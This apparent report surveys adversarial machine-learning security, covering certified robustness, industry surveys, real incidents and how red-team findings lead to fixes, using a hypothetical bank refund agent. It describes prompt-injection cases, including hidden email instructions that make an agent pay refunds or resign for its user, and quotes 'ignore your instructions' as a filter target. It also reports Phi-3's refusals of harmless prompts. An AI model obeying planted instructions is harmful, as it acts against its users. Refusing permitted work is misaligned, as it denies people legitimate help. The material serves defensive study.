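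Certification still takes a lot of computing. In tests reported in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), standard smoothing needed 2,000 runs of the model per image and gave a correct, certified answer for 56% of ImageNet images at a radius of just 0.14. The paper's own method needs 51 runs but gives a weaker guarantee, which allows up to 5% of future images, on average, to be certified even though an attacker has changed the answer. The method also has to be adjusted on sample images that resemble those it will be used on, so representative data is again needed.

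An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the method may be too cautious to prove it. An average certified radius can also hide weak spots. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) picked training images close to a boundary and gave them wrong labels. After training, they measured how small a change would restore the right answer. No change within a certified radius did so, as the mathematics predicts. But under smoothing, the average radius was 0.061 for the mislabelled images and 0.449 for ordinary ones. Under another certified method, about 4.6% of the mislabelled images had a radius of zero, which means no guarantee. The researchers made these images weak deliberately, so the figures do not show how many ordinary images are equally weak.

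### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate shows that an answer will stay the same, not that the answer is correct. If a smoothed fraud filter mistakes a theft for a normal purchase, the certificate may cover that wrong answer. The proof also applies to the mathematical method rather than the software that carries it out. Jung and Szyller cite earlier work in which attackers could exploit rounding errors in the software that applied a certificate.

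The guarantee covers only the kind of change specified in the proof. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a great deal, so it falls outside a small straight-line distance. Researchers have developed separate certificates for such patches, but according to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), most experiments use a single square patch. The guarantee is even less suited to fraud, because a card thief does not have to start from an existing purchase. A certificate for the model also would not have stopped Microsoft's testers from reading the training data in the Azure exercise.

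Text needs another approach because words are separate symbols. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that bell-curve noise has no clear meaning for them. Researchers instead mask or alter parts of the text at random and limit how many words or characters the attacker may change. A jailbreak that rewrites the whole request can easily exceed that limit. Certification also requires running a computationally demanding model many times, which *CluCERT* (2025) identifies as a weakness of earlier methods.

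Some certificates for language models depend on doubtful assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's replies. Its original guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper replaces it with a failure probability estimated from known attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on new attacks behaving like known ones.

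For models that handle both images and text, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that certificates suit individual parts, such as the one that reads images, but largely don't cover how the whole model follows instructions. Agents also have stored memories, which an attacker may corrupt. *SMSR* (2026) offers a certificate for this case, provided the attacker controls no more than a set number of the entries the agent might retrieve. The agent's owner has to enforce that limit by other means, such as restricting who can write to the memory, and a red team can test whether those restrictions hold.

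## Surveys of organisations and records of real attacks

Researchers have questioned the people who build and defend AI systems, and collected accounts of real attacks, to learn how many organisations look for weaknesses in these systems and how many attackers exploit them. Experiments and proofs show only what an attacker could do.

### What 28 organisations told Microsoft

When Microsoft launched Counterfit, it cited its survey of 28 organisations, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organisation. In some organisations, one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees.

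According to the paper's introduction, 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The findings section gives 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. Both figures are close to 90%, but Microsoft publicised only the first.

All 28 organisations called the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software was already secure because large companies had released it.

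The interviewers asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six model stealing and only two adversarial examples. (The published answers add up to 29, although the 28 organisations could each choose only one.) Fifteen months later, Microsoft released Counterfit with only evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples, and the public version still has no poisoning test. The organisations wanted tools, but their answers are weak evidence that they wanted Counterfit in particular.

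About four in five of the organisations in the sample worked in security-sensitive fields, ten of them in cybersecurity, and all had fairly mature machine-learning projects. Most were based in the United States or Europe, and none was a start-up. A typical company at the time was probably less prepared. The interviews are also nearly seven years old and do not cover today's tools for language models.

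### Who has seen an attack

A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 practitioners about their own experience. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said they had seen somebody circumvent an AI system. When asked for details, six of the 24 described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave answers too vague to classify. Only five, or 3.6% of the whole sample, described an attack on machine learning.

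Even those five are doubtful. Two concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In another, job seekers used spam to game a system. The clearest case was poisoning by insiders. Workers hired to label training data feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or sabotaged the labelling. None of the five descriptions mentions an attacker who calculated the smallest change to an input that would fool the model.

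The 3.6% applies only to the survey's respondents, whom the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online groups, including one for users of ART, the library behind many of Counterfit's attacks. People in such groups are more likely than most to recognise an attack. But the survey may also have missed attacks, because respondents can report only what somebody noticed, and an employee of a large company may not hear about every incident there.

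Questions about worry are less reliable than questions about experience. The researchers included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

### How much access outsiders have

For a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could see and do. Only 4.1% said outsiders could reach both the model and its inputs, which open-box evasion requires. The figure rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required.

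The researchers then compared the number of queries an outsider could send with the number that published closed-box evasion attacks need.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
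| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few systems set their limit at the number of queries that most of the attacks need, but the attacks would still work on systems with higher limits or none. For example, an attack that needs 1,000 queries could run against about 24% of the systems in the survey, or 30% of those whose owners answered the question.

Poisoning shows a similar mismatch. Thirteen of the poisoning papers the researchers examined assume that the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Only 6.6% of respondents said that outsiders could reach their final training data. But many respondents collected some of their data from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it first, and nearly half fine-tuned models that others had built.

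These figures cover access by outsiders, not by employees or customers. An intruder with a stolen password, like the one Microsoft's testers imitated in the Azure exercise, would have more access. The survey also left out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to chatbots and agents, which usually accept text from almost anyone.

### The people who do the testing

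Red teamers described their work in two recent interview studies. For one of them, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts for language models. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts and judged their work by attack success rate, coverage and variety. The other two saw it as detecting a known kind of bad content, such as hate speech.

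Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single messages, so their collections would miss attacks that build up over a conversation. Other testers who reuse the prompts would miss the same attacks. The researchers argue that red teamers also overlook who the user is and where the system will operate. One interviewee with a background in machine learning disliked rewriting prompts because it contributed little technically. This preference can steer researchers towards new algorithms and away from the plain requests that ordinary users try.

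Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and one was still at school. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, but only three agreed. The study is therefore a better description of the people who make public test collections than of company red teams.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) studied company practice more directly in *Organization Matters*, interviewing 17 people in China, among them internal red teamers, contractors and product managers. More than half had under a year's experience. They blame many failures on the organisations rather than on the testers' methods, describing resistance to red teaming, inertia, and harms to vulnerable users that nobody noticed until after release. They recommend research with users and testing throughout development. They found participants through social networks and personal referrals, so the study cannot show how common these problems are.

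### The charge of security theater

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes the way companies and governments talk about red teaming as security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The paper responds partly to a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that mentioned red teaming eight times but didn't specify which risks testers should look for or what should happen to the findings.

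The six exercises studied included Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4 and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They differed in their goals, their testers and the access testers had. Many had a target as broad as "harmful" behaviour to encourage testers to explore widely. But testers with little time sometimes kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

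Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and only one led to a published full set of attacks, 38,961 in total. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for every exercise. Before an exercise, organisers should state how much risk they would accept. During it, they should check that the testers' resources match those of a real attacker. Afterwards, they should name the person responsible for each fix.

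The researchers object to presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk, but they accept that companies may use it effectively in private. That concession makes their criticism hard to test, because outsiders cannot tell a thorough private exercise from a superficial one.

Majumdar and colleagues object to the focus on individual models and want testers to examine the people and institutions around them too. They divide red teaming into a micro level, which covers the model, and a macro level, which covers seven stages from a project's inception to its retirement. At the design stage, for instance, a macro-level team would ask how users might game the system or rely on it too much. Such a team needs lawyers, policy staff and experts in the field where the system will be used, as well as engineers.

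Microsoft's account of its 100 products partly answers both criticisms. Its team states a threat model, attacks whole applications and has found flaws unrelated to a model, such as the outdated video software. But the team usually starts with a product the company has already decided to build, so its work does not meet the demand to question the project itself.

The wider programme would also be hard to staff. In 2020 only six of the 28 organisations Microsoft surveyed would assign anyone to the security of their models, and a review of all seven stages would need many more people. Majumdar and colleagues reply that an organisation benefits from knowing about the risks its red team identifies, even if it doesn't address them all. For a small company, a few questions at the planning stage may help more than a long list of jailbreaks, because abandoning a bad idea costs less then.

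### What phishers did to one detector

Criminals rarely answer surveys, but researchers can study records of their attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the records of a commercial system that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate the login pages of banks and other companies. In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated 40 frequently copied websites. It could not classify 9,174 of them with confidence and passed those to human analysts.

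Two of the researchers searched these uncertain pages for signs of deliberate evasion and stopped at 100 examples, after checking about 4,600 pages. The rest were uncertain for other reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from the detector's training data.

The phishers used simple tricks that require no knowledge of the model. On 25 of the 100 pages they had changed the style of the company's name, on 23 they had blurred the logo, and on 20 they had cropped it. They also stretched logos, removed them, or masked part of them. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image.

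The researchers conclude that real attackers prefer low-effort methods, but acknowledge they cannot rule out computed changes, because only the attacker knows for certain how a page was made.

The choice of pages weakens the conclusion further, because the researchers examined only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A computed attack that worked perfectly would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would have seen it. The researchers also searched by eye, and many computed attacks are designed to be invisible. Their search was likely to miss any computed attacks, so finding none should barely change anyone's estimate of how common they are. The study is much better evidence that simple tricks are in use and sometimes work.

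### Why a simple trick may be the better choice

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe the spam defences at Facebook, where one of them worked. A spammer has to get past four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content of a post with the kind of model that researchers usually attack.

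This arrangement makes closed-box evasion difficult. HopSkipJump, for example, needs a clear answer to each of its many queries, but the first layer is designed to stop rapid, repeated queries. A spammer whose post disappears also does not learn which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response next time.

The effort an attack takes also depends on whether it is measured in queries or days. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fooled every detector with every page. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, relied on their knowledge of web pages and used only 320 queries, but made their last submission on day 42. A lone contestant who came third needed 608 queries but finished on day 12. The fourth-place team sent 9,982 queries, which it had probably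 automated.

The competition rewarded low query counts, so the winners spent time to save queries. They spent part of the 42 days watching their rivals, so that figure overstates their effort. A criminal facing a system with no query limit would have little reason to copy them, because automated queries cost less than an expert's time. The cheapest attack is therefore not always the simplest one. Computed attacks make most sense against the 15.6% of systems in Grosse's survey that allow unlimited queries.

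### What "Realized" means in ATLAS

ATLAS records whether anyone has used a technique outside a laboratory. In September 2025 it began to give each technique one of three maturity labels, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as follows:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system has shown that it is effective.
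- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident that targeted an AI system.

By May 2026 MITRE had added a filter for these labels to the ATLAS website, so defenders can separate established threats from emerging ones. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) also describes a move to monthly releases and a faster process for investigating new incidents.

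The labels rank techniques by evidence, not by frequency or damage. A single incident is enough for "Realized", however little harm it did. In version 2026.07 of the catalogue, MITRE gives that label to acquiring public AI artifacts, which can mean just downloading a model or dataset that anyone may use. Attackers often do this to prepare for an attack, but it harms nobody by itself.

The label ATLAS gives a broad technique may not apply to its narrower forms. Acquiring public artifacts is labelled "Realized", but acquiring datasets, one form of it, is only "Demonstrated". A bank that counted the "Realized" techniques in ATLAS would therefore not learn how many serious threats it faces. It would do better to read the incidents behind the labels and ask which could happen to its own systems.

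The labels can also lag behind real attacks. A technique stays at "Demonstrated" until somebody detects a real attack that uses it, publishes it and reports it to MITRE. The catalogue grew from 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025 to 84 techniques and 42 case studies in version 5.4.0, according to LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS*.

### Attacks on real systems

Other collections contain few security incidents. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, but Apruzzese and colleagues found two when they searched it for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, a study by Grosse's group, combines earlier reports with new ones into a database of 32 security incidents. Many happened because an organisation had not followed established security practice. Published accounts tend to leave out details of the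 company and its system, so the attackers' aims are hard to work out.

*Position* (2024), a paper that proposes a standard way to report real attacks on AI systems, mentions malicious software packages, malware that got past a detector, and the manipulation of search engines.

More recent attacks have exploited the way language models follow instructions. In July 2025 an intruder used an access token with excessive permissions to insert a prompt into an official release of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. The prompt was a plain-English instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error had stopped the added code from running.

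Attackers have also planted text in the memories of AI assistants. MITRE added the technique to ATLAS in September 2025, and Microsoft confirmed in February 2026 that real attackers had used it, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a page on a security wiki.

In February 2026 Anthropic alleged model extraction on a much larger scale. It accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to train their own models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it is not a neutral source. If its account is right, some attackers will send millions of queries when the reward is large enough.

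### Cheap attacks or unseen ones

Most of the recorded attacks on classifiers are simple, while researchers get their most striking results with computed ones. One explanation is that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern takes more effort than calculating an adversarial example. He asked "why prioritize this one?" when other methods already got past detectors.

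The surveys support this explanation, because few outsiders can see a model and many cannot query one freely. The phishing pages also support it, because an attacker who can get a page past a detector by blurring a logo gains little from a more elaborate method.

The other explanation is that computed attacks happen but nobody notices. In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to an attack on a machine-learning system. They listed logging and forensic analysis among the missing tools. If a fraud filter's queries are not recorded, its operators cannot tell afterwards that someone spent a night probing it. Microsoft said the same year that it had seen "a notable increase" in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems, and that attackers combined methods such as phishing with techniques aimed at models. It gave no figures for the increase.

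The explanations predict different things, so a company with good records could test them. A bank, for instance, eventually learns from customer complaints of many frauds that its filter accepted. It could check whether the ones the filter had passed with high confidence came after a burst of similar transactions, with small changes from one to the next. Some of these frauds should show that pattern if attackers were secretly computing their evasions, whereas most should look like ordinary thefts that the filter had never learned to recognise if attackers relied on simple methods. The bank's records would not show the pattern if an attacker had practised on a substitute model, so the test could confirm hidden attacks more easily than it could rule them out.

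For now, the evidence favours the view that records show few computed attacks on classifiers mainly because simple tricks are cheaper. Investigators have seen such tricks work, while only a gap in the records suggests hidden attacks. But the evidence on cost is becoming outdated, because Berlin's argument rested on the price of building tools, which software such as Dreadnode's agent has lowered. If attackers do choose the cheapest method that works, computed attacks should become more common as automation spreads.

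### What this means for Counterfit

Counterfit's closest match to the phishing pages is the AugLy collection, which blurs and crops images, so a team that wants to imitate known attackers would do better to start there than with the tool's most sophisticated attacks. The match is only partial, because the phishers often altered just the logo, while blurring a screenshot changes the whole page. Counterfit also has no ready-made way to remove a company's name or lay one login form over another, but a tester could make such pages by hand in an afternoon.

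Computed attacks are still useful for showing how a model fails in the worst case, particularly if outsiders can query it without limit or obtain a similar model to practise on. If an attack needs more queries than each outsider is allowed, its success is weaker evidence of a real risk, unless an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, as Anthropic says its competitors did.

With language models, tests and real attacks are more alike. Many jailbreaks and prompt injections are ordinary sentences, so a tester and a criminal can use the same method with almost no resources. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed several people who took up red teaming after seeing users share jailbreaks online. MITRE has started building automated scenarios that simulate attackers, beginning with prompt injection against companies' chatbots, and plans to connect them to CALDERA, its intrusion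 simulator.

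## How findings lead to hardening decisions

When a test attack succeeds, the system's owner has to decide what to change, if anything. Suppose a bank uses an agent to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. A tester sends the agent an email containing hidden instructions, and in 30 of 100 trials it pays a refund into the tester's account.

### Finding the cause

An engineer first repeats the attack on the same version of the agent and checks the payment records for the refund, because an agent can report a payment it never made. In its guidance on assessing AI risk, Microsoft recommends that teams assign a new version number each time they train a model. Otherwise, investigators may be unable to find the model involved in an incident.

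*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) reports that Google's security teams reproduce each new finding, check whether it duplicates an old one, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. The check for duplicates matters because an automated tool can record the same weakness hundreds of times.

The bank's 30 payments had several causes. The model followed instructions in an email, the agent had permission to pay any account, and nobody had to approve the payments. The engineer can test these causes by changing one at a time. If the attack fails when the agent can refund only the card the customer paid with, the bank can fix the problem without changing the model.

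Harmful content is usually harder to diagnose than an ordinary security flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers who find a prompt that produces such content often have little idea why it worked or which other prompts would do the same.

### Microsoft's bug bar

A bug bar is a table that helps a security team rate flaws consistently. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote Microsoft's first bug bar for machine learning. It describes nine kinds of attack and their business risks but gives no severity levels. In one example, trolls get a moderation system to ban certain words, which locks out legitimate users whose names contain them.

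Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss a flaw's impact in the same terms. The current version rates most flaws by what the attacker could do or by how confidential the exposed information is.

| Finding | Highest rating | What lowers the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Critical | The attack needs some action by a user, such as a click |
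| Evasion | Critical | The attack needs some action by a user |
| Model theft | Critical | The model is less confidential |
| Reconstruction of training records | Important | The data are less confidential |
| Membership inference | Moderate | The data are general or public |
| Harmful content | None | – |

A prompt injection or evasion finding is rated "Critical" only if the attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. The bank's finding probably qualifies. If an employee had to click to release each refund, the rating would fall to "Important", even though the model would be just as easy to fool.

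Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. It does not count extracting an application's hidden instructions as a vulnerability. For reports of harmful content, it decides only whether they are in scope and does not rate them.

Other organisations can't simply copy these ratings. A thief might get a payment past a fraud filter without stealing data or using anyone else's account, so the definition of "Critical" may not apply, however much the bank loses. The current version also has no rating for poisoning.

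### The risk assessment framework

While the bug bar rates individual flaws, the framework Microsoft released alongside the expanded Counterfit covers the protections, or controls, around a whole AI system. It adapts ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and for each control it describes the threat and gives guidance.

The organisation rates each control by how much its absence could harm the business. Microsoft suggests "critical" if the model uses legally protected data, such as medical records, or if an attack could injure someone. It suggests "low" if the model is not in production and reveals nothing about production models. The likelihood of an attack depends on whether attackers can reach the model and whether suitable techniques exist.

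Microsoft also supplies a sample table of attacks, in which evasion has high likelihood and medium impact, extraction has high likelihood and low impact, and poisoning has low likelihood and high impact. The low impact for extraction seems inconsistent with the bug bar, which rates theft of a confidential model as "Critical". A bank might lose little if someone copied its fraud filter, whereas a company that sells access to a model could lose its main asset. Microsoft offers the table as a starting point and suggests that security architects, machine-learning engineers and red teamers fill in their own.

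The ratings are meant to guide decisions, and an organisation may leave out even a critical control if it adds another protection to compensate. Microsoft asks organisations to document any guidance they don't follow, and advises those with no security programme to set one up before using the framework.

### Who decides

Microsoft's red team identifies risks and its product teams fix them. This keeps testers from evaluating their own fixes, but a finding can wait while a product team works on something else. Google names an owner, which at least makes clear who is responsible for a delay.

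At the bank, an engineer can recommend retraining the model, but whoever runs payments has to approve a new refund rule. Accepting the weakness is a decision for someone with authority over the money at risk. The red team should supply the evidence, but it should not be able to close its own finding because the product team is busy.

### Where a fix can act

The bank has at least nine options, and it can combine most of them.

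| Option | What the bank would do | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Teach it to ignore instructions in emails | New attacks may work, and the model may refuse genuine requests |
| Check inputs | Scan emails for hidden instructions | Misses unfamiliar wording and blocks some genuine emails |
| Limit queries and output detail | Cap emails per sender and don't explain refusals | An attacker can use many accounts |
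| Monitor | Flag unusual refunds | Someone has to act in time |
| Reduce permissions | Refund only the original card | Staff must handle the exceptions |
| Patch components | Update the software that opens attachments | Leaves the model's weakness in place |
| Require approval | Have an employee confirm each refund | Causes delay, and busy people approve by habit |
| Withdraw the feature | Turn off automatic refunds | Customers lose the service |
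| Accept the risk | Change nothing and record why | Losses continue |

Changing the model is often the wrong first step. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that for many threats a robust model is not worth its cost, because either an attack is unlikely or a fix outside the model works better. The Azure exercise fits this argument because the testers relied on training data that anyone inside the service could read.

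Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a language model that reads untrusted text may produce any output and may reveal any private information it has. A designer who accepts this will limit what the agent can access. Tech Digest reports similar advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, to reduce the impact of prompt injection rather than expect to eliminate it.

Input checks are becoming harder to write. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. A filter can look for the phrase "ignore your instructions", but a polite request from a supposed colleague looks much like ordinary email.

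How quickly a fix can be deployed also matters. Google can change a rule about web links or user confirmation with a simple configuration update, while retraining takes longer. It uses rules against immediate threats and retrains its detectors on variations of the attack. It also uses a more resistant model, warns users and asks for confirmation before some actions.

Monitoring can also directly use a red team's results. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) recorded the steps agents took during attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated office environment. Their attack generator rewarded progress towards the harmful goal as well as final success. In the Slack tasks, it succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best existing automated method. They then built a monitor that intervenes when an agent's steps begin to resemble the dangerous sequences.

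With the monitor running, attacks from the generator used to build it never succeeded, and the other attacks tested almost never did. The agent still completed its ordinary tasks. The results for the other attacks are more persuasive, because a monitor should do well against the generator it was built from. A harder test would use an attacker who knows which sequences the monitor checks for.

If nobody can trace a model's training data, Microsoft's framework recommends taking the model out of production until the team has matched it to a known dataset.

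### Adversarial training

The best-known way to harden the model itself is adversarial training, in which developers train it on inputs altered to cause errors. In mathematical form, they look for parameters θ that give the smallest value of

average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x + d), y), over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε ].

Here x is an input, y its correct label, f_θ the model and d the attacker's change, whose size may not exceed ε. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the original inputs. Adversarial training first finds the allowed change to each input that raises the loss most, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the changed inputs.

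For the linear fraud filter with weights 3 and 4, the worst change of length ε lowers a fraud's score by 5ε. If ε is 0.5, a fraud that scores 5 drops to 2.5, and the filter still flags it. A fraud that scores 2 drops to −0.5 and gets through. Training on the worst case therefore pushes the filter to score frauds at least 2.5 points above the boundary and genuine payments at least 2.5 below it.

This can make the filter less accurate on unaltered payments. If a fraud and a genuine payment are less than 2ε apart, an attacker could alter either one to produce the same record. The filter can give that record only one label, so it may have to misclassify one of two payments that it could otherwise tell apart.

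Adversarial training also requires more computation. No simple formula gives the worst change to a neural network's input, so developers usually approximate it in several steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step. With ten steps per input, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

Language models have no obvious equivalent of ε, since an attacker can rewrite a whole email. Developers instead search for successful attacks, by hand or with another model, and train on what they find, without knowing whether the search has come close to the worst case.

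### Repeated repairs to Phi-3

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), an early account of this process, describes a "break-fix" cycle for the company's small Phi-3 language models. The developers assembled safety examples, trained the model, ran benchmarks and gave the best candidates to the red team. They used the results to choose the next training examples, and repeated the cycle several times.

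The red team worked independently of the people training the models. It imitated a novice who asks directly for harmful content and a moderately skilled user who tries known jailbreaks. It ran many of the tests with PyRIT and checked the automated scores by hand.

After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful replies on average to a set of the red team's prompts. The developers had written some of their training examples in response to the same team's findings, so this figure may overstate the improvement against unfamiliar attacks. It is still good evidence that the repairs worked on the problems the team had found.

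The drawback appears in the final models' results on XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that a cautious model might mistake for harmful.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Llama 3 refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium did and far fewer of the harmless ones, so some of Phi-3's unnecessary refusals were probably avoidable, even though Microsoft describes a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. The table compares finished models, so it does not show how much the repairs increased refusals.

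Phi-3.5-MoE, from the next generation, still produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages tested when testers used a role-playing conversation over several turns. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a two-week exercise in which Phi-4 resisted a wide range of jailbreaks. Attack text that the testers had computed on Phi-3-medium did not work on it either. The testers found several other risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with more training.

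### Gemini and browser agents

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests whether instructions hidden in material that Gemini's tools retrieve can make the model mishandle a user's data or permissions. Google reports that training on adversarial data significantly strengthened its Gemini 2.5 models against such attacks. Gavish says that hardening Gemini has reduced successful attacks without making routine work less efficient, but gives no figures for either claim.

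OpenAI has described its process in more detail than its results. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about a browser agent that can click, type and send email for its user. OpenAI trained another language model to attack the agent. This attacker tries an idea in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. Outside attackers cannot see the agent's reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage.

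In one test, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against the strongest attacks and improved the safeguards around it. OpenAI also advises people to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require logging in, and to check what they are approving when the agent asks for confirmation.

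After the update, the agent detected the malicious email and warned the user. This shows that OpenAI repaired one failure, but the company did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update. A spokesperson declined to say whether the number of successful injections had measurably fallen, according to BusinessGhana.

Anthropic published rates for its Chrome extension when it released Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced. Its automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment.

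| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The table separates each model's own resistance from the protection added by safeguards. For every model, the old safeguards helped only a little and the improved ones helped a lot. The improvements included better classifiers, which scan web content for injections, and a better response when a classifier finds one.

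These rates are the share of attempts that succeeded. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once in about 76% of environments. The true share is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the weaker environments, but Anthropic did not publish that figure. Anthropic calls even a 1% rate a "meaningful risk". Its announcement also includes no figures for how often the safeguards interfered with ordinary browsing.

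By July 2026 OpenAI had a stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its earlier models were "highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red and that training against it made GPT-5.6 much more robust. OpenAI would need to test GPT-5.6 against attacks from another source to show that this resistance is general.

### Retesting the bank's agent

Suppose the bank retrains its agent's model and repeats the test with the same judge and settings. The attack now succeeds in 12 of 100 trials, down from 30. The drop is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 29 points. Retraining almost certainly helped against this attack, but it may have prevented anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of the successes.

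Google compares its defences in a similar way, running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with each defence on and off. The bank should also give both versions a set of genuine refund requests, because an agent that has stopped working properly will resist many attacks. Similarly, Zhu and Yang point out that weaker agents may have low attack success rates only because they could not complete the attacker's task.

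The bank can then compare costs. If it receives 1,000 malicious emails a year and loses $200 each time one succeeds, retraining would cut the expected annual loss from $60,000 to $24,000, saving $36,000. Given the uncertainty in the test, the saving could range from about $14,000 to $58,000.

If retraining costs $20,000 and causes 500 wrongly refused refunds a year, which staff resolve for $10 each, the first-year cost is $25,000. Retraining might not pay for itself that year. If restricting refunds to the original card costs $10,000 to set up and sends another 500 cases to staff, its first-year cost is $15,000. The restriction would prevent nearly all of the $60,000 loss, even when the email still fooled the model.

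The restriction protects only refunds. If the agent can also change a customer's address, an attacker may use that instead, so the bank may still want the retrained model.

### When a fix fits only the tested attack

The model may have learned to recognise the testers' wording without learning to ignore instructions in emails generally. To find out, the bank can leave a different kind of attack, such as instructions in an attached invoice, out of the training data and then test the model on it.

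Suppose the invoice attack succeeded in 15 of 50 trials before the repair and 13 of 50 afterwards. The drop is 4 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from a 14-point rise to a 22-point fall. The repair may have done nothing for invoices or helped as much as it did for emails. About 80 trials of each version would give the bank an 80% chance of detecting another fall from 30% to 12%.

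Google generates many variations of each new attack and divides them into training and validation sets. The validation set shows whether a defence has memorised particular examples. Because both sets may contain versions of the same technique, holding back a whole technique from training is a stricter test.

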